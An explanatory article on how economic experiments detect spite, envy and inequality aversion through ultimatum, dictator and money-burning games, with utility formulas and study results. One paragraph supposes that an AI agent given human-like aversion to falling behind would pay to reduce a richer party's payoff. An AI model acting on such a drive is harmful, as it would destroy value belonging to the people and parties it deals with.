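# Spite, envy and paying to reduce others' payoffs in economic experiments

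## What spite and envy are, and how a laboratory can detect them

Spite is the wish for another person to have less, for its own sake. It shows when someone accepts a loss, or forgoes a gain, to lower what another person gets. Envy is pain at another person's superior fortune, qualities or achievements. Experimental economists study both with small games played for money, in which one participant can reduce another's earnings.

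In a very simple game of this kind, two strangers, Ann and Ben, have 10 dollars each, and only Ann has a decision to make. She may give up 1 dollar to make Ben lose 5. If she does, nobody receives the money, so Ann ends with 9 dollars and Ben with 5. Abbink and Herrmann (2009), in *The Moral Costs of Nastiness*, offered pairs of participants nearly this choice, except that both players could do it to each other at the same time. A minority paid to reduce the other player's money.

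A purely self-interested player, which in economics means someone who cares only about the money she takes home, never pays. Ann takes home 10 dollars if she does nothing and 9 if she pays. If Ben can destroy her money too, she still ends up 1 dollar better off by not paying, whatever he does, and she cannot deter him next time because the two will not meet again. A participant who pays therefore either wanted something besides money or misread the situation. Many different motives lead to the same payment, and most research in this field tries to tell them apart.

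### Motives that produce the same act

Unconditional spite is the simplest candidate. Fehr and Schmidt (2006), in *The Economics of Fairness, Reciprocity and Altruism*, define a spiteful person as one who always values other people's payoffs negatively, whoever is ahead and however fairly the others have behaved. The simplest form of the economist David Levine's formula for this preference is U = x + a·y, where x is the player's own money, y is the other player's, and a is negative for a spiteful player. Ann pays if a is below −0.2, which means that each dollar taken off Ben's earnings is worth more than 20 cents to her.

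Fehr and Schmidt's definition covers both envy and spite, but envy requires someone better off. If Ann and Ben each have 10 dollars, she has nothing to envy. If Ben has 20, she may pay to reduce his payoff to 15. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Envy* entry, most philosophers who define envy treat it as distress at lacking a good that a rival has, and many, though not all, add a wish that the rival not have it. Malicious envy motivates pulling the better-off person down, while benign envy motivates raising oneself to that person's level. Ann's game can detect only malicious envy because it gives her no way to raise her own payoff. The entry also distinguishes envy from resentment, which includes a moral complaint. Ann might resent Ben's 20 dollars if he had cheated to get them.

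An inequality-averse person dislikes payoff gaps both when she is behind (disadvantageous inequality) and when she is ahead (advantageous inequality). Her choices look just like an envious person's when she is behind, but differ when she is ahead and gives some of her money away. Researchers have not always distinguished spite from envy and inequality aversion. Fehr and Schmidt cite an experiment by James Andreoni and John Miller in which 23 percent of participants "behaved spitefully", but these people cut the other player's payoff when that player was better off than they were, which envy or inequality aversion would also predict.

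Ann may also be responding to something Ben did, or something she thinks he is about to do. Negative reciprocity is harming someone because they have harmed you or meant to. Pre-emptive retaliation is harming someone because you expect them to harm you in the same round. Since Ann and Ben decide simultaneously, her payment cannot protect her own money and only ensures that Ben loses too.

People also punish norm-breakers who have done nothing to them. In an experiment by Fehr and Urs Fischbacher, player A had 100 tokens and could pass any number of them to player B, who had none. Player C, with 50 tokens, watched and could spend 1 token to take 3 away from A. When A passed on less than half, roughly 60 percent of the Cs punished. Revenge cannot explain this, because A had not harmed C. Envy might explain some of it, since an A who keeps everything has twice as much as C.

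Ann may also pay because she wants to rank higher. Paying makes her poorer but moves her from a tie to first place, with 9 dollars against 5. Staněk, Krčál and Čellárová (2025), in *Money burning is driven by reciprocity rather than spite*, count both the desire to harm and the desire to beat others as spite, because the two predict identical choices in their games. The desires still differ, since someone who only wants to lead would be just as content to get there by earning more.

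Finally, Ann may pay because she is confused, or because the experimenter seems to expect it. In *A simple stress test of experimenter demand effects*, Fleming and Zizzo (2014) gave 64 participants six vouchers each, worth 50 pence apiece in university cafés, and asked how many they wanted to shred. About one in three shredded at least one of their own vouchers, although this hurt nobody else. Those who destroyed more also handed back more cash to the experimenters in a separate task. Fleming and Zizzo attribute the pattern to experimenter demand effects, which are changes in behaviour caused by cues about what is appropriate. Some destruction in any such game may therefore happen only because participants are offered the option. To weaken this cue, Abbink and Sadrieh (2008), in *The Pleasure of Being Nasty*, placed the choice to destroy within a much longer task of evaluating magazine advertisements.

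An experimenter can separate several of these motives by changing Ben's situation. In the three versions below, Ben has done nothing to Ann or anyone else, so she has no reason to pay out of negative reciprocity or to punish a norm-breaker.

| Ann's motive | Ben has 10 and cannot act | Ben has 20 and cannot act | Ben has 10 and Ann expects him to destroy her money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional spite | Pays | Pays | Pays |
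| Wish for rank | Pays | Pays only if she would catch up or overtake | Pays, to avoid trailing |
| Envy or inequality aversion | Does not pay | Pays | Pays |
| Pre-emptive retaliation | Does not pay | Does not pay | Pays |
| Confusion or obedience | May pay | May pay | May pay |

An experiment comes closest to isolating spite when the partner has the same earnings as the subject and cannot act. Even then, subjects might pay to reduce the partner's earnings because they want to rank higher or are obeying the experimenter.

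### The Fehr–Schmidt utility function

A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the person prefers. In 1999 Fehr and Schmidt, in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, proposed one for people who care about payoff gaps. With two players it is:

U_i = x_i − α·max(x_j − x_i, 0) − β·max(x_i − x_j, 0)

Here x_i is player i's own money and x_j is the other player's. The first "max" term is the amount by which i is behind, and the second is the amount by which she is ahead. Each is zero otherwise. A positive α means that she dislikes being behind, and a larger α means that each dollar of the gap bothers her more. A positive β means that she dislikes being ahead. If β = 0.5 and she is ahead, she is indifferent between keeping a dollar and giving it to the other player. A negative β means that she enjoys her lead. If both parameters are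 zero, she cares only about her own money.

Fehr and Schmidt assumed that β lies between 0 and 1 and is never larger than α, so that being behind hurts at least as much as being ahead. They wrote that people with a negative β "clearly exist", but left them out because such people have virtually no effect on the equilibrium, the stable pattern of play, in the paper's bargaining, market and cooperation games. That reason does not apply to Ann's game, where a taste for being ahead can decide the outcome.

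Whether Ann pays depends on how much she and Ben start with. If both have 10 dollars, her utility is 10 when she abstains and 9 − 4β when she pays, so she pays only if β is below −0.25. If Ben has 20 dollars instead, her utility is 10 − 10α when she abstains and 9 − 6α when she pays, so she pays if α is above 0.25. More generally, a player who is behind will give up 1 dollar if this reduces the other player's payoff by at least (1 + α)/α dollars, which is 1.25 dollars when α = 4.

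*Meta-Analysis of Distributional Preferences Estimates* (Nunnari and Pozzi, 2022) pooled 289 estimates of these parameters from 40 articles. The mean was 0.467 for α (95 percent interval 0.302 to 0.642) and 0.331 for β. Someone with these values would pay to take 5 dollars from Ben if he had 20 dollars, but not if he had 10. An ordinary dislike of being behind is therefore enough to make someone destroy a richer person's money.

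It can also produce pre-emptive retaliation. Suppose both players have 10 dollars, both can act, and Ann expects Ben to pay. If she abstains, he ends with 9 and she ends with 5, which gives her a utility of 5 − 4α. If she also pays, both end with 4, and she prefers this if α is above 0.25. If she expects Ben to abstain, a positive β keeps her from paying. As Staněk and colleagues point out, the game becomes a coordination game for such players, and they may both abstain or both pay, depending on what each expects the other to do.

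### What the formula leaves out

The Fehr–Schmidt function depends only on final amounts of money, so it cannot represent why Ben acted as he did. Fehr and Schmidt acknowledged that intentions matter but left them out because modelling beliefs about another player's reasons requires a more difficult branch of game theory, and the best-known model of that type at the time covered only certain two-person games. They also noted that α and β can reflect a concern for intentions, since a person who punishes bad intentions behaves as if she disliked being behind. An α estimated from games with deliberate unfairness may therefore partly measure reciprocity, which is a reason for caution with the pooled average.

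Jeon and Mago (2026), in *The Dark Side of Human Decision-Making*, give a fuller function for a player who chooses whether to destroy:

U_i = (E_i − c_i·d_i − δ_j·d_j) + s(π_i, π_j) + a_i·d_i + b_i·(δ_i·d_i) + r_i(d_j)·d_i

The variable d_i is 1 if player i destroys and 0 if she does not, and d_j records the other player's choice in the same way. The bracket is the money she keeps: her starting sum E_i, minus the cost c_i of destroying, minus the damage δ_j if the other player destroys. The term s covers relative payoffs (π stands for each player's final money), and the two gap terms of Fehr and Schmidt fit there. The term with a_i is pleasure in the act itself, and the term with b_i is pleasure that grows with the damage. The last term, r_i, makes destruction more attractive to someone who sees herself as a victim. (Jeon and Mago write α and β for a and b. Those letters have nothing to do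 with Fehr and Schmidt's α and β.)

If Ben has as much money as Ann and cannot act, and Ann does not care about relative payoffs, she pays when a + 5b is greater than 1. An experimenter could distinguish pleasure in the act from pleasure in the damage by varying the damage, because someone who enjoys only the act will pay as readily to destroy 2 dollars as 5. The reciprocity term does not separate negative reciprocity from pre-emptive retaliation, because Jeon and Mago let it depend on both harm that has already happened and harm the player only anticipates.

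Pleasure in harming someone is evidence of spite only when the victim has given no offence. Fehr and Schmidt's 2006 survey describes a brain-imaging experiment by Dominique de Quervain and colleagues in which participants could punish a partner who had abused their trust. The dorsal striatum, a region that responds to rewards, was more active when the punishment cost the partner money than when it was only symbolic. The participants apparently enjoyed the harm, but this doesn't establish spite because the partner had wronged them first.

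Neither function has a term for whether a player deserves his earnings. Ben's 20 dollars count the same whether he worked for them, drew a lucky number or profited from a rule that shut Ann out. Yet people do respond to such differences. Fehr and Charness (2024), in *Social Preferences*, treat merit, luck and equality of opportunity as influences on how people judge a distribution. Jeon and Mago survey experiments on procedural fairness, meaning whether the process that produced the earnings treats the players alike. An experimenter who finds more destruction after an unfair procedure cannot explain it with a function of final payoffs alone.

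### How experimenters narrow the possibilities

Anonymity removes the hope of building a reputation and much of the fear of reprisal. Participants may be anonymous only to one another or also to the experimenter. Jeon and Mago report a study by Tobias Vorlaufer with 480 people in rural Namibia, in which adding anonymity from the experimenter did not increase destruction. When the experimenter could identify participants but the other players could not, 29.8 percent destroyed money. The figure was 19.4 percent under complete anonymity and 15.8 percent when participants had to disclose their choice to the experimenter in person. Experiments also compare open treatments, in which the victim can see who destroyed the money, with hidden treatments, in which random losses disguise the destruction.

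In one-shot play, the players interact only once, so they have no reason to reduce others' payoffs as a warning for later rounds, or to hold back for fear of later revenge. Removing the fear of revenge may have the larger effect, because Karakostas, Tran and Zizzo (2025), in *Experimental insights on antisocial behavior*, found more antisocial behaviour in one-shot interactions. Some economists object that people misapply habits from daily life, where revenge can be useful, to a single encounter in a laboratory. Fehr and Schmidt agree that everyday norms shape play, but doubt that people make systematic mistakes in choices as simple as accepting or refusing a sum of money.

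When an experiment uses real stakes, participants take home the money they have left at the end of the game. Jeon and Mago report that when David Masclet and a co-author compared real with hypothetical money, people destroyed slightly less when the money was real, but responded in much the same way to the price of destruction and the initial distribution of wealth.

Under the strategy method, participants state in advance what they would do in every situation that might arise, and the experimenter then carries out the choice that applies. This yields data on situations that rarely occur. Brandts and Charness (2011), in *The strategy versus the direct-response method*, give the example of a game with 66 pairs in which only five first movers passed the decision to their partners. The strategy method produced 66 responses instead of five. In their survey of 29 comparisons, 16 showed no difference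 between the methods, four showed a difference and nine were mixed. Punishment was the notable exception. In one game, 42 percent of players punished a selfish move they had just seen, but none did when they had to decide beforehand. The strategy method may therefore miss anger that people feel only when they have just been provoked.

Staněk and colleagues used this method to sort people by motive. Each participant said whether she would burn half of her partner's money if the partner had burned, and whether she would if the partner had not. Someone who burns in both cases fits the description of spite. Someone who burns only in reply to burning could be reciprocal or inequality-averse, so the participants also faced a richer partner who had no decision to make. An inequality-averse person burns that partner's money, while a reciprocal person has no reason to. Burning was free, so even weak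 motives could show, but selfish people had no reason to prefer either choice and could choose at random. The experimenters checked for random choices by looking for inconsistent answers. The study may also undercount burners because every participant made all the decisions, and Karakostas, Tran and Zizzo found that such within-subject designs underestimate destruction.

In the dictator game, one player divides a sum and the other has no say. Recipients get between 10 and 25 percent on average. Fear of the recipient's response cannot explain these gifts, because recipients cannot refuse or retaliate. A dictator who gives from this position of advantage shows that she does not simply want others to have less. A gift of zero could reflect either selfishness or spite, since a selfish dictator and a spiteful one would both keep everything. To tell them apart, the experimenter has to let the player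 lower the other person's payoff without gaining any money.

These distinctions matter for artificial intelligence because some researchers discuss building agents with human social drives, and the experiments show part of what those drives do in people. By Fehr and Schmidt's formula, an agent with Nunnari and Pozzi's average aversion to falling behind would have a reason to pay to reduce a richer party's payoff, even if it were not spiteful.

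## Refusing unfair offers in the ultimatum game

In the ultimatum game, a proposer suggests how to split a sum of money, for example 20 euros, with a responder. If the responder accepts, both receive the proposed amounts; otherwise, both get nothing. A responder who turns down 4 euros costs the proposer 16, so a rejection can look like spite. But she may instead be angry at an unfair offer, or dislike ending up with less than the proposer.

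If both players care only about their own money, and each knows this about the other, the responder accepts any positive offer, since even one cent is better than nothing. The proposer foresees this and offers the smallest amount the rules allow. Game theorists call this outcome the subgame perfect equilibrium, meaning that each player's plan is the best one at every point the game could reach. *More than Thirty Years of Ultimatum Bargaining Experiments* (Güth and Kocher, 2013) reports that chimpanzees come close to this prediction but people do not.

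Werner Güth ran the first ultimatum experiment with two students, Rolf Schmittberger and Bernd Schwarze, and they published it in 1982. Falk's lecture slides, *Bargaining experiments*, give the figures. In 21 pairs, proposers divided sums of 4 to 10 German marks. All offered more than 1 mark, the average offer was 37 percent, and seven offered exactly half. When the participants played again a week later, the average offer fell to 32 percent, only two proposers offered half, and responders rejected five of the 21 offers.

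Later experiments produced similar results. *Cultural Differences in Ultimatum Game Experiments* (Oosterbeek, Sloof and Van De Kuilen, 2004) pooled 75 results from 37 papers. On average, proposers offered 40 percent of the money and responders rejected 16 percent of offers. The rejection rate is low partly because most proposers avoid very low offers. Güth and Kocher report that responders almost always accept offers of 40 to 50 percent, but that acceptance drops quickly towards zero for offers below 20 percent.

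Confusion does not explain these rejections well, because people become less willing to accept low offers when they play repeatedly with changing partners. In one 100-round experiment, proposers and responders quickly settled on equal shares.

### What it takes to reject 4 euros out of 20

In the Fehr–Schmidt formula, a responder rejects a low offer if α, the strength of her dislike of being behind, is high enough. If the proposer keeps 16 euros and offers 4, accepting leaves the responder 12 euros behind. Accepting gives her a utility of 4 − 12α and rejecting gives her 0, so she rejects if α is above 1/3. If the proposer keeps 12 and offers 8, accepting gives her a utility of 8 − 4α, so she rejects only if α is above 2.

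A spiteful responder makes very similar choices. In Levine's formula, U = x + a·y, accepting 4 of 20 euros is worth 4 + 16a, so she rejects if a is below −0.25. The table gives the thresholds for five splits of the 20 euros.

| Responder gets | Proposer keeps | Inequality-averse responder rejects if α is above | Spiteful responder rejects if a is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18 | 0.125 | −0.11 |
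| 4 | 16 | 0.33 | −0.25 |
| 6 | 14 | 0.75 | −0.43 |
| 8 | 12 | 2 | −0.67 |
| 10 | 10 | Never rejects | −1 |

Someone with Nunnari and Pozzi's average α of 0.467 and a spiteful person with an a of −0.3 both reject 4 euros and accept 6, so an experimenter who sees only their answers cannot tell them apart.

Rejecting a low offer also costs the responder little compared with what the proposer loses. In a 16/4 split, the proposer loses 4 euros for every euro the responder gives up, compared with 1.50 euros in a 12/8 split. People who want to punish greed, people who hate being behind and people who want others to have less will therefore all reject low offers more often than high ones.

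Under both formulas, the size of the pot makes no difference. Offering 4,000 euros out of 20,000 instead of 4 out of 20 makes every amount a thousand times larger but leaves the thresholds unchanged. Early experiments seemed to support this. Falk describes one in which Elizabeth Hoffman, Kevin McCabe and Vernon Smith raised the pot from 10 to 100 dollars, and some responders still turned down as much as 30 dollars. Lisa Cameron used pots of up to 100 dollars in Indonesia, where annual output per person was 670 dollars, and found that rejections did not depend on the stakes.

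Later, however, Oosterbeek and colleagues found fewer rejections with larger pots. List, Hoffman and colleagues (2011), in *Stakes matter in ultimatum games*, used much larger sums than earlier studies and a design that led proposers to make many low offers. As the pot grew, responders became less likely to reject an offer of the same percentage, and the rejection rate approached zero. Most people, then, will reject an unfair offer only while it costs them little. Either spite or a commitment to fairness could weaken in this way.

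### Fairness and envy as rival explanations

A responder who rejects 4 euros may be punishing the proposer for breaking a norm of equal sharing. Under this fairness interpretation, she gives up money to uphold a rule that benefits others, and many researchers have treated rejections as evidence that people enforce cooperation at their own expense. Another interpretation is spite: she would simply rather both players get nothing than let the proposer keep 16 euros.

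In *The role of envy in ultimatum games*, Kirchsteiger (1994) showed that the second kind of motive could account for the main experimental results. In his simplest model, the responder's utility is y − b·x, where y is her own money, x is the proposer's, and b lies between 0 and 1. This is Levine's formula with the sign of the parameter reversed. Kirchsteiger calls the motive envy, but it is closer to unconditional spite, because every euro the proposer receives lowers the responder's utility even when she has more money. Proposers make substantial offers because they fear rejection, and rejections happen because proposers sometimes underestimate b.

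Kirchsteiger had several reasons to doubt that fairness explains behavior in the ultimatum game. Proposers usually keep more than half, even though the experimenter assigns the roles at random, so nobody has earned the better one. People also give away considerably less as dictators than as proposers, so much of a proposer's apparent generosity must come from fear of rejection.

He also drew on two-round games, in which a responder who rejects an offer can make a counteroffer, but the amount to be divided shrinks before she does. In an experiment by Jack Ochs and Alvin Roth, 81 percent of counteroffers gave the responder less than the offer she had just rejected. These responders gave up money for a better position relative to the other player.

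These observations are evidence against proposers being fair-minded, but they show less about responders. A proposer has as much reason to fear an indignant responder as an envious one, and a person who cares about equality may also prefer a small equal share to a larger unequal one. Kirchsteiger accepted that envy was only one possible explanation and suggested an experiment to test it. After accepting an offer, the responder would choose how much of her own gain to sacrifice to increase the proposer's. An envious responder would always sacrifice as little as possible. If responders sacrificed more after better offers, they would have to be using some idea of fairness to compare payoffs.

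Spite can make fair offers more common. In *The evolution of fairness through spite*, Forber and Smead (2014) simulated an evolving population. Some individuals proposed 90/10 splits and others equal ones, and some rejected unfair offers while others accepted anything. The spiteful type made unfair offers and rejected them. When individuals met at random, the spiteful type died out, and on average 29 percent of offers in the evolved populations were fair. In a second version, each individual met a different type 15 percent of the time and a random partner otherwise. The spiteful type then survived in most runs, and the average share of fair offers rose to 61 percent.

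This happens because rejecting a 90/10 offer costs the proposer nine times as much as it costs the responder. Rejecting an equal offer hurts both equally, so a spiteful individual gains no relative advantage over someone who offers half. The model concerns inherited behaviour, and its spiteful individuals need not feel ill will. It shows that fair offers can spread even if responders don't care about fairness.

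### Offers that the proposer did not freely choose

Experimenters can test whether responders care about intentions by having a computer or a random draw set the offer. A responder who cares only about the final amounts will treat a random 9/1 split exactly like one the proposer chose. Camerer and Thaler (1995), in *Anomalies*, reviewed the experiments and concluded that responders reject an offer only if they know that it is a small share of the pot and that the proposer chose it. In their retrospective, *How Werner Güth's ultimatum game shaped our understanding of social behavior*, van Damme, Binmore and colleagues (2014) make the weaker claim that responders are more likely to accept a 9/1 split if it results from chance.

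Other games limit what the proposer can offer. A proposer who picks 9/1 when she could have picked 5/5 has been greedy, but the same split reveals little about her character if the rules allow only unfair offers. Van Damme and colleagues report that responders are more likely to accept it in this case too.

The amounts of money are the same in all these versions, so only a concern with the proposer's behaviour can explain the difference in rejections. This is evidence of negative reciprocity, in which the responder reacts to a person who has treated her badly. Unconditional spite, envy of the proposer's larger payoff and inequality aversion would lead to the same rejections whether or not anyone chose the split. They can explain why responders reject random offers, but not why they reject more offers when a proposer chose the split.

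Güth and Kocher describe further experiments that fit this pattern. In the "Yes-No game", the responder must accept or reject without seeing the offer. In the first laboratory study of this game, responders accepted, even though proposers offered less than in ordinary ultimatum games. A responder who strongly dislikes getting less than the proposer, and expects a poor offer, would have reason to reject. In another experiment, proposers could choose not to know what the responder would get, and responders then accepted almost every offer.

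How players get their roles also matters. When Güth and Reinhard Tietz auctioned the roles, participants paid about twice as much to be proposers as to be responders. Equal splits almost disappeared, and responders typically got about a third of the pot. Participants apparently thought that proposers deserved more because they had paid more, a concern for procedural fairness.

Anger also plays a part in rejections. Veronika Grimm and Friederike Mengel found that responders rejected fewer unfair offers when they had to wait before answering. A short wait should reduce anger, but not a settled wish for others to have less. Matthias Sutter and colleagues found more rejections under tight time pressure, although this effect disappeared when people repeated the game.

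### Rejections that leave the proposer's money intact

In the impunity game, the proposer keeps her share even if the responder rejects the offer, so a rejection reduces only the responder's payoff. If the responder rejects an offer of 4 euros out of 20, the proposer still gets 16 and the responder gets nothing. Rejecting therefore does not satisfy spite or punish the proposer, and it makes the outcome worse for a responder who dislikes inequality, because the gap between their payoffs grows from 12 euros to 16.

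*Characterizing Ultimatum Game responders* (Chowdhury, Rangaswamy and Kolte, 2026), a review of 31 studies, reports that people are most likely to reject unfair offers in the ultimatum game and least likely in the impunity game. Proposers take advantage of this. Falk describes an experiment by Gary Bolton and Rami Zwick in which every proposer made the purely self-interested offer in the last five rounds of the impunity game.

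Many people who reject in the ultimatum game therefore do so because the proposer loses money. This is equally consistent with spite, punishment and inequality aversion, so the impunity game cannot distinguish among them. It is more useful for identifying people who reject as a gesture. Chowdhury and colleagues cite evidence that some responders reject unfair offers to avoid accepting an inferior status, which they can do even when the proposer loses nothing.

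### Rejecting unfair offers while giving nothing

Researchers can also study how people who reject unfair offers behave when they divide the money themselves. In *Fair and unfair punishers coexist in the Ultimatum Game* (2014), Brañas-Garza, Espín and colleagues had the same participants play both the ultimatum game and the dictator game. The first study used a representative sample of 754 adults in a Spanish city, whom interviewers visited at home. The second used 623 first-year university students in a laboratory.

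The pot was 20 euros in both games. As dictators, participants could give an anonymous stranger any amount in steps of 2 euros. As responders, they used the strategy method for offers from 0 to 10 euros. The order of the games was random and did not affect the results. One participant in ten received real payment.

The researchers concentrated on people who rejected every unequal offer, including 8 euros out of 20.

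| | City residents | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 754 | 623 |
| Rejected every unequal offer | 45% | 19% |
| Of these, gave half as dictators | 70% | 72% |
| Of these, gave nothing as dictators | 17% | 15% |

Participants who gave half and participants who gave nothing were about equally likely to reject every unequal offer, and both groups did so significantly more often than those who gave something in between. Brañas-Garza and colleagues concluded that two very different groups reject unfair offers, which they called prosocial and spiteful.

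Brañas-Garza and colleagues called the second group's combination of rejecting unequal offers and giving nothing as dictators an "unequivocal symptom of competitive spite". A purely selfish person also gives nothing as a dictator, but accepts any positive offer. A person who values fairness rejects unequal offers, but shares equally as a dictator. A spiteful person who wants the largest possible lead over others keeps everything as a dictator and rejects any offer that would leave her behind.

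That conclusion is too strong. Under the Fehr–Schmidt formula, a dictator gives money away only if β, her dislike of being ahead, is above 0.5. Someone with an α of 2.5 and a β of 0.3 rejects 8 euros out of 20, because 8 − 4 × 2.5 is negative, and gives nothing as a dictator. Yet she dislikes being ahead, so she would never pay to reduce the payoff of a person who had as much as she did. Her choices match those of the "spiteful" group, but she rejects the offer only because she dislikes being behind.

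Negative reciprocity could also lead some people to keep everything in the dictator game and reject low offers in the ultimatum game. They may feel entitled to everything when they are in charge but resent others who act the same way. This is a double standard, but they harm only people who have treated them badly. The dictator game cannot reveal this motive because the recipient has done nothing to provoke the dictator.

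The design may also have raised the number of rejections. Since only one participant in ten was paid, rejecting 8 euros cost at most 80 cents on average, and people reject more when less is at stake. The strategy method may have contributed too. Oosterbeek and colleagues found that responders are less willing to accept offers under this method, although Brandts and Charness's survey suggests that it usually weakens punishment.

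The second group was small, even if everyone in it was spiteful. The percentages imply that it included about 58 of the 754 city residents (8 percent) and about 18 of the 623 students (3 percent). These figures could understate how common spite is, because they leave out milder cases. For example, a person whose a is −0.3 gives nothing and rejects 4 euros but accepts 6, so she is not counted among those who rejected every unequal offer.

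The evidence about the larger group is stronger. About seven in ten of the people who rejected every unequal offer gave away half of their 20 euros as dictators. Someone who wants others to have less would not do that, so most of the strictest responders in these two samples were not generally spiteful.

### Recent work on motives for rejection

A newer theory appears to reach the opposite conclusion. In *Social preferences or moral concerns*, Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2025) combine the Fehr–Schmidt formula with a moral motive, in which a person asks what would happen if everyone acted as she does. She puts weight κ, between 0 and 1, on this question and the remaining 1 − κ on the money she actually receives. They prove that a responder in this model rejects some positive offers if and only if she has "a positive degree of spite".

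Morality amplifies the effect of disliking being behind. Suppose a responder would accept any offer that she would make herself. If everyone acted like her, all offers would succeed, so turning down a stranger's 4 euros does not change the moral part of her utility. Accepting the money raises her utility by only 4(1 − κ), while being behind still lowers it by 12α. She rejects if α is above (1 − κ)/3. Raising κ from 0 to 0.5 lowers this threshold from 1/3 to 1/6. If α is zero, she accepts every positive offer, however moral she is.

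However, "spite" in this theorem means a positive α, which Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe note is equivalent in their setting to aversion to being behind. A person who cares about equality also has a positive α. The theorem therefore shows that rejection in this model requires some dislike of being behind, a conclusion that supporters of the fairness reading can accept. The model also has no term for the proposer's intentions, so it cannot explain why people accept a bad offer more readily when chance produced it.

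Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe also estimated the parameters from another team's experimental data and used them to predict how people would play. When they sorted people into three types, two rejected some positive offers. One of these gave nothing as a dictator, and the other gave a substantial share. Brañas-Garza and colleagues found a similar split, although the predicted rejection thresholds were lower than those in the earlier experiments.

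Willingness to reject offers may also be partly learned. In the experiment in *Advantageous and disadvantageous inequality aversion can be taught through learning* (2025), participants responded to offers, learned about another person's preferences, and then responded to offers from new proposers. As the title indicates, they could learn an aversion to inequality, whether it favored them or the other person.

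Some offers gave the responder 90 percent. Spite is a very unlikely reason to reject these, because she would give up 9 dollars for every dollar the proposer lost. In the Fehr–Schmidt formula, she would reject only if her β were above 1.125, outside the range Fehr and Schmidt allowed. A person who rejects such an offer is more plausibly following a norm about what is acceptable.

Chowdhury and colleagues list spite among many motives, including anger, mood, social norms and a sense of ownership. They don't estimate how much each contributes, and they could not do so from the ultimatum game alone. A responder who rejects a low offer would nearly always have earned less than the proposer by accepting it, and the proposer usually chose that split. Experiments with random offers remove the proposer's choice but not the unequal payoffs, so even they lack the equal, passive partner that a test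 for spite needs.

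## Paying to burn other players' money

In a money-burning game, players end up with unequal earnings, and each may then pay to destroy part of the others' money, with no material gain. Unlike a responder who refuses a low offer in the ultimatum game, a player who burns money is not responding to an offer. Most later work builds on the experiment Zizzo and Oswald (2001) reported in *Are People Willing to Pay to Reduce Others’ Incomes?*. Most players burned money even at a price of 25 pence per pound destroyed, which Zizzo and Oswald had assumed would deter most people.

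### The Warwick experiment

Zizzo and Oswald held 29 sessions at Warwick University in July 1998, each with four players. Most of the 116 participants were students. Screens hid them from one another, and they left one at a time.

The session began with ten rounds of betting. In each round a player received 100 "doblons", worth 0.6 pence each, and chose how many to stake. She had a one-in-three chance of getting back three times her stake, and otherwise lost it. Zizzo and Oswald also widened the gaps that luck produced. The two players whose surnames came first in the alphabet received 130 doblons a round instead of 100, plus a gift of 500 after the betting. Everyone could see this on screen. When the burning began, the advantaged players had about 11 pounds on average and the disadvantaged players about 6.

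Each player now saw all four players' totals and could enter an amount to "eliminate" from any of them, including her own. Destroying one doblon cost 0.02, 0.05, 0.1 or 0.25 doblons, depending on the session. Players could try out different amounts before making one final decision, and all four decisions took effect at the same time. Everyone also kept a 3-pound fee that nobody could burn.

In these sessions, 62.5 percent of players burned other players' money, and the average player lost 48.7 percent of her earnings. That rate of burning is unusually high compared with the pooled figure of 22 percent for money-burning treatments in the online appendix to *Experimental Insights on Anti-Social Behavior*.

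The share of players who burned others' money was not significantly related to the price of burning. Players destroyed an average of about 940 doblons each at prices up to 0.1, with no clear trend in that range, and about 525 at 0.25. They therefore spent more on burning as it became more expensive, giving up an average of 14.6 percent of their own earnings at 0.25.

Burners mostly targeted richer players. About three in four took at least as much from the richest of the other players as from the second richest, and at least as much from the second richest as from the poorest. Random burning would produce some of this pattern, because rich players have more to lose. Zizzo and Oswald simulated random burning and found a correlation of 0.16 between a target's rank in wealth and her rank in losses. The correlation among the real players was 0.58.

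Burning also depended on where the target's money came from. Disadvantaged players burned roughly one extra doblon for each doblon that a target owed to the experimenters' favouritism, and considerably less for each doblon won by betting. Advantaged players responded about twice as strongly to betting gains as to gains from favouritism. Zizzo and Oswald suggest that disadvantaged players were targeting undeserved money, while advantaged players expected the others to burn their money and wanted to retaliate. One player who had received the gift and won the most doblons wrote of expecting to be "fried" by the others and added, "So I fried them first".

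That player was describing pre-emptive retaliation. The evidence on whether it mattered that money was undeserved is less direct, because almost all the rich players were also the favoured ones. Zizzo and Oswald acknowledge that they cannot cleanly separate a dislike of undeserved money from a dislike of richer people with their design.

### When the Fehr–Schmidt formula predicts burning

Suppose that there are only two players and that the potential burner is behind. At price p, destroying one unit of the other player's money costs her p, so the gap between them shrinks by 1 − p. Her utility changes by

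−p + α(1 − p)

She burns if α is greater than p/(1 − p). At a price of 0.02, she needs an α above about 0.02. At 0.25, the highest price, she needs an α above 0.33, which is still below Nunnari and Pozzi's average of 0.467. Because the formula is linear, anyone who starts burning continues until she has caught up. At the highest price, a player with 1,000 doblons facing one with 1,800 would spend 267 to destroy 1,067, leaving both with 733.

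If she is ahead, burning one unit widens the gap by 1 − p and changes her utility by −p − β(1 − p). This change is positive only if β is below −p/(1 − p), which is negative. So in this two-player case, someone who dislikes inequality never burns a poorer person's money.

The Warwick game had four players, which raises the α needed to justify burning. The general formula averages the gaps over all the other players. When the poorest player burns a doblon belonging to one of the others, she gains on that player but falls p further behind each of the remaining two. She burns only if α is greater than 3p/(1 − 3p).

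| Price of destroying one unit | Two players, burner behind: α above | Two players, burner ahead: β below | Poorest of four players: α above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.02 | −0.02 | 0.06 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | −0.05 | 0.18 |
| 0.10 | 0.11 | −0.11 | 0.43 |
| 0.25 | 0.33 | −0.33 | 3.00 |

A poorest player with an α of 0.467 would burn at the three lower prices but not at 0.25. The formula therefore predicts far fewer burners at the highest price, unless most people have an α above 3. If 60 percent of people had an α that high and nobody's was negative, the average would be at least 1.8, almost four times Nunnari and Pozzi's estimate. An ordinary dislike of being behind can explain burning at the lower prices, but not why so many people burned at 0.25.

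The formula also fails to explain why Zizzo and Oswald found practically no correlation between a player's wealth and how much of the others' money she burned. It predicts that the richest player in a session burns money only if she enjoys her lead or expects the others to burn so much of hers that she ends up behind.

### Mistakes, empty balances and expected retaliation

Confusion may account for a few of the burners, but hardly for most of them. Zizzo and Oswald encouraged players to practise, and in 16 of the 29 sessions they explained aloud that no one could earn anything by destroying money. They used a questionnaire to identify ten people who seemed to have misunderstood, and 62.3 percent of the remaining players burned. Within this group, fewer players burned in sessions with the spoken explanation than in those without it (58 percent against 67), but the share of earnings destroyed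 was larger (58 percent against 46).

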